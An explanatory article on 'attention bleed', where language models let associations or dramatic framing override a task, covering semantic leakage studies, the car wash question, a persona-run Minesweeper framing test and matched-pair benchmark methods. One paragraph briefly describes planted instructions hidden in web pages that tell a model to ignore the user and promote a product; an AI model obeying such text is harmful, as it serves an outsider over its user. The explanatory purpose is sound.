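# Attention bleed in language models: when strong associations override the stated task

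## What attention bleed is and where the name comes from

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes follow an association with a word in the prompt instead of doing the stated task. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it completed the sentence with "school bus driver". Liking yellow has no bearing on a man's job, but American school buses are yellow, and the two presumably appeared together many times in the model's training text.

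Attention bleed is a language model's tendency to give a strong association more weight than the task content. An association is a link, learned in training, between something in the prompt and a typical continuation or answer. The task content is the facts, rules and question that determine the correct answer. Framing is the wording, story or stakes around a problem, which a writer can change without changing the task content. For example, rewriting a logic puzzle as a scene with a ticking bomb changes the framing but not the answer.

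The yellow example only partly fits this definition, because the prompt sets no task with a correct answer for the association to override. In a full case, the details of the task determine the correct answer, and the model gives a different one. For example, it advises someone to walk to a nearby car wash, even though the car has to be there. The word "attention" refers to a part of the model, but the name is not evidence that this part causes the error.

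### How a model produces an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the token that comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The conversion from scores to probabilities is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

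where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness the pick allows.

Suppose a model can answer only "mine" or "safe", and "mine" has a logit 0.4 higher. The model answers "mine" in about 60% of runs at temperature 1, about 69% at temperature 0.5, and practically all runs near temperature 0. If a change of wording then puts "mine" 0.4 behind, its share drops from about 60% to 40% at temperature 1, but from nearly 100% to nearly 0% near temperature 0, even though the logits shifted by the same amount in both cases. A percentage of changed answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

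Log-probabilities avoid this problem. They are the logarithms of the probabilities (about −0.51 and −0.92 for the 60% and 40% above), and the difference between them is the lead of 0.4. A tester who can read them can see how much a rewording shifted the model's probabilities, even when its top answer stayed the same. Many commercial services do not expose them, so the tester has to sample by running the same prompt many times and counting the answers.

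A transformer, the design behind most current language models, represents each token as a list of numbers. Attention is the step in each layer that updates this list with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. The model computes the weights afresh for each prompt. Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, called attention heads. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* explains that a causal mask restricts a token to the words that came before it.

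*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) illustrates how this mixing can go wrong. In its example, a man on a fishing trip goes to "the bank", and the model is asked whether he can use a cash machine there. A model that has not used the fishing trip to interpret "bank" may answer yes. That model uses too little of the context, whereas the model in the yellow example uses context it should have ignored. The answer sounds equally familiar in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from the answer which fault occurred. The fault may also lie outside attention, since the other layers of a transformer hold learned associations too.

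### Semantic leakage

The yellow example is a case of semantic leakage, the best-documented relative of attention bleed. Gonen and colleagues named it in work published in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They define it as "undue influence of semantic features from words in the prompt on the generation". The influence is undue when the output is closer in meaning to the prompt than one would expect in natural text.

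To measure it, they wrote 109 test prompts by hand on topics such as colours, animals, food, songs and occupations, and paired each with a control prompt that leaves out the concept being tested. For example, they paired "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "His favorite food is". GPT-4o completed the koala prompt with "eucalyptus leaves". They then check which of the two completions is closer in meaning to "koalas". A pair scores 1 if the test completion is closer, 0 if the control completion is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score over all pairs, expressed as a percentage. A model without leakage should score 50%.

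The prompts that contain idioms are perhaps the most telling. In one, a woman gets cold feet when it is her turn to speak, and a day later she stays at home because she got hurt in her... GPT-4o continued with "ankle". The literal sense of "cold feet" affected the continuation, although the prompt used the phrase only to mean that she lost her nerve.

Gonen and colleagues ran the prompts on 13 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Where possible, they took ten samples at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.5. They judged closeness with three automatic measures that compare texts as numerical vectors. Every model leaked on every measure, with Leak-Rates from 61.2% to 85.5%.

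The Leak-Rate is higher than the share of answers that leaked, because some answers fall closer to the concept by chance. If a share $s$ of the answers always falls closer to the concept and the rest split evenly, the Leak-Rate is $s + (1-s)/2$. GPT-4o's Leak-Rate of 76.9% on one measure, BERTScore, then corresponds to a share of about 54%, which is still a lot. The Leak-Rate doesn't measure how strong each leak was, because it records only which completion was closer.

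The result with the most practical weight concerns instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. For Llama, Gonen and colleagues could compare the same model before and after it. These are the Leak-Rates on BERTScore:

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% |
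| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% |

The increase is statistically significant in every pair except Llama 2 13B, and the other two measures show the same pattern. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning may reward leaking answers because they are less generic and seem more informative, but they left that idea for later work. If it is right, the effect is partly a by-product of users wanting less generic answers, and training it away could make answers duller.

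The effect of temperature was less clear. The Llama models leaked most at temperature 0, which suggests that the leaked answer is often the model's most probable one rather than a result of random sampling. The GPT models showed no trend.

Automatic similarity scores are noisy, so two native English speakers who did not know the purpose of the study also judged a subset of the pairs. For the tuned Llama 3 70B, their judgments gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the automatic measures. The annotators agreed well with each other (a rank correlation of 0.68) but only moderately with BERTScore (0.39). The human judgments confirm the leakage, but at a somewhat lower rate than the automatic measures, which are not very reliable for individual pairs.

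The effect also appeared outside short English sentences. With prompts in Chinese, in Hebrew, and in either language mixed with English, human judges put GPT-4o's Leak-Rate between 70.6% and 78.4%. In longer texts, a story about a child named Coral was full of seashells, crabs and dolphins, and a request for a recipe to cook in a blue pan produced one for blueberry pancakes.

The definition compares the model's output with natural text, but the Leak-Rate compares it with the same model's output on a barer prompt. Gonen and colleagues did not ask people to complete the sentences. GPT-4o completed "He is a doctor. His favorite song is" with "Stayin' Alive", and a person might well try for a joke too, assuming the first sentence is there for a reason. A Leak-Rate above 50% therefore shows that the concept influenced the output, but the argument that this influence is undue depends on the choice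 of prompts. That argument is easy to make when the model gives eucalyptus as a man's favourite food. Gonen and colleagues say that leakage is not necessarily good or bad. For wrong answers they point to overshadowing, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2024, where a strong association in a question crowds out the parts that matter more.

The 13 models all date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, which is trained to write out its working at length before it answers, so the exact rates may not apply to the models of late 2026.

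*Llama See, Llama Do*, a 2025 conference paper, later identified a simpler factor. It reports that language models assign higher logits to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, and calls this contextual entrainment. Meaning still matters, since false statements in the context had a larger effect than true ones. Entrainment complicates testing, because if one version of a prompt contains the word "mine" more often than the other, the model may answer "mine" more often simply because the word was repeated.

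### The Rosencrantz Lab and the name

The name "attention bleed" comes from the Rosencrantz Lab, an online project of Franklin Baldo. *Flipping Rosencrantz's Coin (v5 Draft)* (Baldo, 2026) gives his affiliation as the state attorney general's office of Rondônia in Brazil. According to Rosencrantz Lab's *About the Lab*, AI personas do the research. They write papers, criticise one another's papers and propose experiments under written rules, and a paper counts as published once three personas have signed it. Rosencrantz Lab's *Our Researchers* lists nine personas with their prompts. Several have the names and career details of real scientists. Those scientists did not write the papers, and the papers are not evidence of what they think. Baldo also has a persona, so a model may have written even the papers under his own name.

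The personas spent much of their effort debating whether a world that a language model describes has its own physical laws. Most of that debate is not useful to someone who studies reasoning errors, apart from one experiment.

The test used a grid from Minesweeper, a game in which the number in an open cell is the count of mines next to it. The numbers in this grid made a mine in one hidden cell possible but not certain. The script gave the same grid to gemini-3.1-flash-lite, a small Google model, 20 times in each of two framings. The model had to reply with a single token, "mine" or "safe", in the format that *The Single Generative Act* (2026) sets out. In the "High-Stakes Bomb Defusal" framing, the model answered "mine" in 100% of the runs, according to Rosencrantz Lab's *Lab State Dashboard*. In the "Abstract Mathematical Grid" framing, it did so in 3 of the 20 runs (15%). Rosencrantz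 Lab's *Session 30 Log* (2026), dated 6 March, records the result and gives "Attention Bleed" as the explanation.

*The Observer's Invariant* (2026) credits the term to the lab's complexity-theorist persona. Before the test was run, that persona's page, Rosencrantz Lab's *Scott Aaronson* (not the work of the computer scientist of that name), stated that any shift in answers between the framings would confirm "Attention Bleed". A shift could not confirm it, because one would be expected under almost any explanation. Baldo (2026), on the opposing side, still accepts the label and the mechanism in *Falsification as Confirmation*, and disputes only whether to call it a failed computation or a law of the model's world. The v5 draft then withdraws the larger claims about physics and keeps the claim about the effect of local wording.

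Nobody at the lab had measured attention. *Empirical Report* (2026) announces a plan to mask the attention weights and see whether the shift disappears. *Percy Liang*, Rosencrantz Lab's page for the persona that runs experiments (not the real researcher), mentions only a stub of that test.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference across the 40 runs. If both prompts had the same underlying rate of "mine" and the runs were independent, a split as lopsided as 20 against 3 would occur about once in 40 million repeats of the test. The size of the shift is less certain. With 20 runs, the true rate under the abstract wording could be between about 3% and 38%, and the dashboard doesn't list the temperature used.

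The result also can't separate the effect of the story from the effect of its wording. The two prompts differ in plot and stakes, but also in vocabulary and perhaps in length or in how often they mention mines, and there was only one version of each. Contextual entrainment could account for part of the gap. The dashboard records a version of this objection from inside the lab, that removing the narrative also changes the text of the prompt. Separating the two effects would require testing several bomb stories and several plain rewordings on many grids. The figures show that the answer moved, but determining which framing moved it further from the truth would require knowing the true probability of a mine in the undecided cell.

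Another result on the dashboard makes the drama look less essential. In ten runs per framing, the same small model scored 100% with abstract wording and with formal set notation, and 10% when the prompt used the language of quantum mechanics. Quantum vocabulary carries no danger at all. (The planned protocol in Rosencrantz Lab's *Quantum Framing Complexity Test* again calls for an ambiguous grid, and the dashboard does not explain which answer counted as correct.)

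The lab later asked whether a larger model would be less prone to the shift. *Empirical Report* gives the probability of "mine" for gemini-3.1-flash-lite and for the larger gemini-pro, first in a baseline query detached from the narrative and then in three framings with letters for names:

| Prompt | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | gemini-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Family A | 0.78 | 0.59 |
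| Family C | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Family D | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The largest departure from the baseline fell from 0.22 to 0.15, and the report concludes that scale reduces the effect without removing it. The evidence for this is weak. The average departure barely changed (0.10 against 0.09), and for Family C it grew from 0.01 to 0.15. The report doesn't give the number of runs, but even with 100 per cell, a drop from 0.22 to 0.15 would be well within sampling noise.

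It is also doubtful that this test included a bomb. In the quantum test, Family A was the abstract grid, Family C the set notation and Family D the quantum wording. *Scaling the Horizon*, a popular account from Rosencrantz Lab, attributes gemini-pro's range of 0.51 to 0.66 to a ticking bomb. If the letters kept their meaning, 0.51 comes from the abstract grid and 0.66 from the set notation. The small model would then also have answered "mine" 78% of the time under an abstract wording, against 15% in the first experiment. Differences in the grid or the prompt might explain that, but either way the two experiments do not measure the same thing, so 0.22 is not a smaller version of the jump from 15% to 100%.

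The lab adds to the confusion by using $\Delta_{13}$ for two different measures. *Empirical Report* uses it for the difference between two probabilities, while *Empirical Evaluation* (2026) uses it for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Some of the lab's other data were not real. The experimenter persona's page reports that a supposed perfect correlation between two separate boards came from a script with hard-coded answers, and that another script used a prompt to imitate a different type of model. An early test in Rosencrantz Lab's *Scott Aaronson Session Log 2* simulated the model's responses. The bomb experiment appears sounder, since the lab's records describe a script that called the Gemini model through its API and saved the answers to a results file. It is still one small result from an unusual source, so anyone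 who wants to rely on it should rerun it, which would cost very little.

### Sycophancy and planted instructions

Two other faults can produce the same wrong answer. One is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with the user. A sycophantic model might change its answer to match a user who writes "I'm fairly sure this cell is a mine." In attention bleed, nobody in the prompt has expressed a view on the answer. The bomb story would be a poor test of attention bleed if it included a character who believes the cell is mined.

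Planted instructions are commands hidden in material the model is supposed to process, such as a line in a web page telling it to ignore the user's request and recommend a certain product. A model that obeys is following an order from the wrong source. An association involves no order, so a model that mentions a school bus after reading "He likes yellow" is not obeying an instruction.

The remedies differ as well. A filter that looks for commands in a document would not catch the bomb story, and training a model to disagree with users when they are wrong would not obviously help it with a puzzle in which the user has no opinion. Real prompts often mix the three problems. A worried user may describe an emergency, say what they think the answer is and paste in an email with instructions to act immediately. To find out whether an association changed the answer, a tester has to leave opinions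 and commands out of the prompts or keep them the same in both versions.

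## Building and scoring a matched pair of prompts

A matched pair is two prompts that differ in one chosen respect, so that a tester can trace a difference in the answers to that change. A single prompt is not enough because a wrong answer may come from an association, a misreading or an unlucky sample, and a right answer may come from a habit that happens to suit the question. The car wash question of February 2026 has produced many examples of both.

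### The car wash question

A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. That requirement is a hidden constraint, a condition the answer must meet although the prompt does not state it. The prompt does state the distance, and people usually walk short distances.

The question appeared on the social network Mastodon on 15 February and soon reached the programmers' forum Hacker News. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version 20 times without further instructions and got no correct answers.

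The broadest test came from Opper AI, which sells access to many models. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that the company asked 53 models to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give their reasoning. In a single run of each model, 42 chose walking. Opper then ran every model ten times. Five models chose driving in all ten runs, 33 never did, and 15 gave mixed answers.

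Several results changed in the second round, which used ten runs instead of one. Perplexity's Sonar had answered correctly in the first round but failed all ten runs in the second. Kimi K2.5 had also been correct but now got five of ten right, while GLM-4.7 had been wrong and now got six right.

The reasoning in Sonar's one correct answer had little to do with the car. It was that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes, so driving 50 metres is cleaner. The answers in the ten later runs used the same reasoning but concluded that the user should walk.

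Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose driving. Some of the others presumably didn't read carefully, since they were choosing between two buttons with nothing at stake. But the question is a little ambiguous, and some may have assumed that nobody would ask it unless walking made sense. When Opper polled newer models, Claude Opus 5 chose driving but listed cases where walking would be right, such as booking an appointment or dropping off keys.

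Opper's later polls take only one answer per model and contradict each other. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, GPT-5.5 chose driving and Claude Fable 5 chose walking. GPT-5.5 chose walking when Opper asked again in the same words, and Claude Fable 5 chose driving in another Opper poll with slightly different wording. In a larger Opper poll of 35 models, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

In the poll that included Opus 5, every model chose driving, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6. That may reflect better reasoning, or the models may have seen the answer in training. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the research scientist Marina Danilevsky argues that the example no longer works because it is on Reddit: "It's been learned." A test of a current model should use new questions.

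### From one question to a pair

The tester first writes down the task content, including the correct answer and why it is correct. The viral wording leaves out where the car is, so a stricter version (invented here) might read: "My car is parked at my house. I want to wash it at the car wash 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive there?"

The tester then changes only the first sentence, to "My car is parked at the car wash". The goal, the distance and the two options stay the same, but the user should now walk. A model that reacts only to the distance will give the same answer to both versions, and so will a model that has memorised "drive" as the answer to car wash questions.

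Changing only one fact between paired prompts is difficult. HOB, a benchmark of 500 prompts released in 2026, contains 142 questions with a hidden constraint and 141 rewrites that remove it. In one original question, the user needs to have the car washed before a road trip. In the rewrite, the user needs to pick up a gift card from the car wash counter for a friend's birthday. The rewrite removes the constraint but also changes the errand and the occasion, and any of these changes might alter the answer. HOB's builders audited 100 such pairs and found that the two prompts differed in length by an average of 10 words. In only four pairs were the prompts within two words of each other in length and at least 80% similar in their characters.

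The same researchers then built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs that meet both limits. Each edit changes a single fact and leaves the goal unchanged. The prompts in a pair differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

Human raters have to confirm that the edit does what the tester intended. For CORE-100, five people answered each version of a scenario, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A pair stayed in the set only if at least four of the five preferred the intended action in each version. Two auditors also compared the versions side by side to check that only the intended fact had changed.

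The builders started with 141 candidate scenarios, excluded 24 for specific faults and discarded 17 more that failed the last round of rating. One excluded scenario relied on the false assumption that household bleach can't treat a swimming pool. Another relied on the assumption that jewellers don't replace watch batteries, but many do. A model that "fails" such an item may have given a correct answer.

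Raters can establish the right answers to a set of questions, but this doesn't make the questions typical of everyday use. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) selected the 1,145 trap questions of their SaliTrap benchmark because they expose failures, so scores on it do not estimate how often such failures occur.

Once the pair is fixed, the tester runs both versions many times with the same settings. The tester also has to account for the order of the options, because some models favour whichever comes first. CORE-100 lists the constrained action first in 43 scenarios and second in 57.

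How many runs are enough depends on the precision the tester needs. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the observed count, and it behaves sensibly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Wunderlich compares GPT-5, which chose driving in seven runs out of ten, with the human figure of 71.5%. But seven out of ten is consistent with any true rate from about 40% to 89%. Even ten out of ten is consistent with a true rate as low as 72%, so Opper's test can barely separate its five most reliable models from the average person.

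*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to Jo's experiment, shows how extra runs narrow the estimate of a prompt's accuracy. One of its prompts produced 20 correct answers out of 20, which is consistent with a true accuracy as low as 84%. A repeat gave 100 out of 100 and raised that lower limit to 96%.

The forum post *The Car Wash Problem* uses Fisher's exact test to compare two prompts. The test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both prompts had the same true rate.

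Extra runs of one prompt reduce the uncertainty about that prompt only. After a thousand runs of the car wash question, we would still know very little about how a model answers a question about tyre shops. CORE-100 samples each prompt just seven times but has 100 scenarios. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the scenarios, since variation between scenarios is the main source of uncertainty.

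The last step is to score the replies. With free text, a program can search for phrases that recommend walking or driving, but it should count the stated reason separately, as *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* did. In one condition, where a long production prompt surrounded the question, 6 of 20 replies correctly recommended driving and 7 mentioned that the car had to be there, but only 2 did both. The other four correct replies didn't mention why driving was necessary.

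A forced choice between two labelled options makes replies easier to score. At least 99.3% of each model's replies on CORE-100 followed the required format. But a model can't ask where the car is or recommend driving with a caveat, as it might in a real conversation.

### Three controls

Adding a bomb story to a prompt raises the stakes, but it also makes the prompt longer and may move the facts further from the question. Replacing the story with a neutral passage of the same length, in the same place, separates these effects from the effect of danger. If a story about a board game changes the answers as much as the bomb story does, danger did not cause the change.

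CORE-100 uses this control to test hints. One version of each scenario states the constraint outright, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Another adds an irrelevant clause of similar length and form. Meta's Llama 4 Scout answered 80% of the original questions correctly, compared with 97% when the prompt stated the constraint and 81% when it included the irrelevant clause. The improvement therefore came from the hint's content, not the extra words.

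A plain paraphrase helps measure the baseline variation in a model's answers. Replacing "Should I walk or drive?" with "Is it better to go on foot or by car?" changes neither the task content nor the framing, but it may still shift the answers. The baseline includes both that shift and the variation between repeated runs. A bomb story has an effect of its own only if it shifts the answers by more than this baseline.

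The tester also needs a version of the prompt in which different facts change the correct answer. A model that answers "safe" to every Minesweeper question would seem unaffected by the bomb story, but it would fail a version in which "mine" is correct. For a hidden constraint, the matched pair already contains this control, so its two halves need to be scored together.

### Selectivity

Let $p_A$ be the share of runs in which the model picks the constrained action when the constraint applies ("A" for active). In the car wash pair, this is how often it chooses driving when the car is at home. Let $p_R$ be how often it picks the same action when the edit has removed the constraint. Selectivity is the difference:

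$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that chooses driving only when the car needs to be moved has a selectivity of 1. A model that always chooses driving answers every ordinary car wash question correctly, but its selectivity is 0, the same as choosing by coin flip.

Selectivity has a simple relation to accuracy. The model is right in a share $p_A$ of the runs with the constraint and $1 - p_R$ of the runs without it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

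$$\frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}$$

The model can make two kinds of error. Under-activation, $UA = 1 - p_A$, is how often it misses a constraint that applies. Over-activation, $OA = p_R$, is how often it acts on a constraint that doesn't. A test that includes only questions with the constraint reports $p_A$, which differs from balanced accuracy by

$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{p_A + p_R - 1}{2} = \frac{OA - UA}{2}$$

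One-sided accuracy therefore flatters a model whenever it over-applies constraints more often than it misses them.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect $p_A$ of 1.00 on CORE-100, but its $p_R$ was 0.18. Its selectivity is 0.82 and its balanced accuracy 0.91, so the one-sided score is 0.09 too high. GPT-5.4 had 0.92 and 0.31, which gives a selectivity of 0.61 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.81. Its one-sided score is too high by 0.11. All ten models in the test had a positive gap:

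| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
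| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Opus 4.6 ranks first on one-sided accuracy and fourth on selectivity. GPT-5.4 falls from seventh to ninth. The order at the top is uncertain, because with 100 scenarios the standard error on the removed side alone is around 0.03 to 0.04. The table describes models as of July 2026, and newer ones have come out since.

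The human raters chose the constrained action in 96.5% of ratings when the constraint applied and 9.8% when it didn't, a selectivity of 0.87. The same ratings were used to select pairs for the benchmark, so this figure is probably higher than new raters would score. The best models have roughly the same selectivity.

$p_A$ differed widely between kinds of constraint, which the averages don't show. Pooled over the models, it was 0.73 for presence constraints, where something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. It was between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other kinds, which include tasks that are physically impossible by the chosen means, such as carrying a sofa home on foot, and errands to a shop that is closed.

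GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action in only 47% of samples with a presence constraint, but it never missed any other kind of constraint. When the prompt described someone going across the street to have new tyres fitted to their car, models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

HOB's results are similar, using more prompts but less closely matched pairs. The 14 models tested averaged 84% on questions with a constraint, but 62% when the constraint concerned presence. They averaged 74% on the rewrites without a constraint. HOB also varied the strength of the misleading cue in 19 scenarios, such as by making the car wash nearer or further away. Average accuracy was 70% with the strongest cue and 84% with the weakest.

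Paired scoring matters for remedies as well, since prompts that raised accuracy on HOB barely improved selectivity on CORE-100.

### How distance and constraint combine

Selectivity counts only final choices. To find smaller shifts, the builders of CORE-100 tested seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They placed "Final:" at the start of the model's reply and read the log-probabilities of the two possible answers:

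$$s = \log p(\text{WALK}) - \log p(\text{DRIVE})$$

A positive score favours walking. The score was computed at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop. For the coffee shop, unlike the car wash, a short distance is a good reason to walk.

If the constraint determined the answer, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. For six of the seven models, it was positive at 100 metres and fell gradually as the distance grew. The curve had much the same shape as the coffee shop curve (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97) but was lower by 2.0 to 10.1 on average. Qwen3-4B, for example, first favoured driving at 1 kilometre for the car wash and at 10 kilometres for coffee. Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash from 10 metres onward. Sweeps for a petrol station and a tyre shop gave similar curves.

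The constraint had an effect, sometimes a large one. The average drop for Qwen3-4B was 10.1, which divides the odds of walking by about 24,000. At 10 metres, however, its score for the car wash was still 12.8, or odds of roughly 360,000 to 1 in favour of walking. A tester who counted the model's answers at that distance would find a selectivity of practically zero and might conclude that the errand had no effect.

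The researchers also hid or replaced parts of the prompt. Removing the distance usually changed the score more than removing the goal did. The ratio of the two changes ranged from 0.5 to 38 depending on the model and the replacement text, so it supports only a rough ranking.

The fixed "Final:" made the models answer without reasoning first, so these scores describe only immediate answers. The coffee shop prompts are also an imperfect control because they describe a different errand and sometimes put "only" before the distance. The shift between the curves therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

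The models handled other constraints better. In one sweep, a cheaper venue could not do the job, and five of six models favoured the workable option at every price tested. In another, the user had to bring a heavy purchase home, and four of six favoured the workable option at every distance tested. A further sweep made a nearby shop sound more and more suitable for a tyre repair, ending with a petrol station that had a car care centre. Such a place might well repair tyres, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it.

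### A puzzle whose answer should stay the same

With framing the aim is reversed: the wording changes and the answer should not. The following example is invented, including all its figures.

Three cells lie in a row, and exactly one contains a mine. Nothing distinguishes the cells, so each has a 1/3 probability of containing it. The model has to answer whether the first cell is more likely to be "mine" or "safe". The correct answer is "safe", with a probability of 2/3. The prompt includes the words "more likely" because without them, a model might answer "mine" in a third of its runs to match the odds, and it would be hard to call that an error.

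The tester writes the puzzle in plain wording, as a paraphrase, as a story about a family playing a board game, and as a story about a bomb disposal team. The two stories have the same length. All four versions contain the words "mine" and "safe" equally often, because models tend to repeat words from the prompt. Each version runs 200 times:

| Version | "Mine" answers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
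| Plain wording | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3% to 10% |
| Paraphrase | 16 of 200 | 8% | 5% to 13% |
| Board game story | 22 of 200 | 11% | 7% to 16% |
| Bomb story | 58 of 200 | 29% | 23% to 36% |

The share of wrong answers is 23 percentage points higher with the bomb story than with the plain wording. Comparing the bomb story with the board game is fairer, and that difference is 18 points (95% interval about 10 to 26). The remaining 5 points may come from putting the puzzle in a story at all, or from chance, since the interval for that difference just includes zero.

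With only 20 runs per version, similar rates might have produced 2 "mine" answers for the board game and 6 for the bomb. By Fisher's test, a gap at least that large would occur in nearly a quarter of repeats even if the stories made no difference.

A flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes between two versions, can mislead here. If the tester takes the most common answer to each version, the flip rate is zero, because "safe" is the most common answer to every version. Comparing single runs doesn't work either, because two runs of the bomb story would disagree 41% of the time ($2 \times 0.29 \times 0.71$), more often than a board game run and a bomb run would (34%, or $0.11 \times 0.71 + 0.89 \times 0.29$). The shares in the table are easier to interpret.

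The tester still has to change the facts. Suppose two of the three cells contain mines, so that "mine" becomes correct, and the model now answers "mine" in 184 of 200 runs with the plain wording (92%) and 196 of 200 with the bomb story (98%). The bomb story makes the model answer "mine" more often on both grids, whether or not that is correct, but on this grid alone it would seem to make the model more accurate. Selectivity, the rate of "mine" answers when "mine" is correct minus the rate when it is wrong, is 0.92 − 0.06 = 0.86 with the plain wording and 0.98 − 0.29 = 0.69 with the bomb story.

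As with the Rosencrantz Lab's test, a general claim would need several grids and several stories of each kind, with the uncertainty calculated across them.

### When the grader knows too much

Testers often use another language model to grade free-text replies, because reading thousands of them takes too long. With matched pairs, telling the grader what the question is meant to test can ruin the result.

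CORE-100 demonstrated the problem with 480 replies whose choices were already known. GPT-5.4 graded each reply twice, under two sets of instructions. One set contained only the question, the correct answer and the reply. The other also described the scenario's constraint, for instance that a drive-through requires a vehicle. This description was the same for every version of the scenario, including the one where the constraint no longer applied.

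With the first set of instructions, the grader correctly graded all 480 replies. With the second, it correctly graded all 360 replies to the other versions but only 25 of the 120 replies to questions without the constraint. Of those 120 replies, 96 were correct, but the grader marked 95 of those 96 wrong.

The constrained action was chosen unnecessarily in 24 of these 120 replies, so the real over-activation rate was 20%. Based on the grader's verdicts, it would be 99%. With this grader, a model with excellent selectivity would appear to have almost none, and a tester who looked only at the questions with the constraint would never notice the error.

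HOB's grader also received the constraint, although its instructions for the rewrites said the constraint had been removed. Two people regraded 300 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. They agreed with it on only 75% and 87% of the rewrites, compared with 89% to 97% of the other items. HOB's figures for over-activation are therefore less reliable than those from CORE-100, which used a simple program to read the chosen option. A tester who needs an AI grader should give it separate instructions for each version of a pair and check a sample of its verdicts by hand, especially for the version without the constraint.

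## Measuring how much answers change with wording alone

A tester has to measure how often neutral rewording changes a model's answers before attributing changes to attention bleed. If a bomb story flips 20% of the answers and neutral rewording also flips 20%, the bomb may have had no effect.

A format change affects only surface details, such as capitalization or the punctuation before an answer. A paraphrase expresses the same task in different words. Neither should affect the answer, so both can serve as a baseline. A directing instruction tells the model to concentrate on one aspect of the problem, such as whether a claim could be false. Because this may change the answer for a good reason, it isn't a suitable baseline.

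### Early results on format and paraphrase

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the spacing, capitals, separators and option numbering in prompts for 53 classification tasks. For each task they measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and the worst format. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5, which they tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

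The 76-point gap is the largest of many comparisons, so the median is a better guide to an ordinary task. Even the median is a gap between the best and worst of ten formats, so two formats picked at random would usually differ by less.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, did the same for paraphrases. They collected about 5,000 reworded instructions for 25 tasks, used instructions that other people had written by hand for 14 more, and tested 20 models on a total of 6.5 million prompts. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of the model Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Because no single wording can be relied on to suit every model, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing with many paraphrases.

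### The objection that scoring causes the variation

Some of this variation may come from the scoring. A program that looks for "(B)" will mark "the second option" wrong even when (B) is correct, and a new prompt can change how a model phrases its answer without changing the answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such scoring errors account for much of the reported sensitivity.

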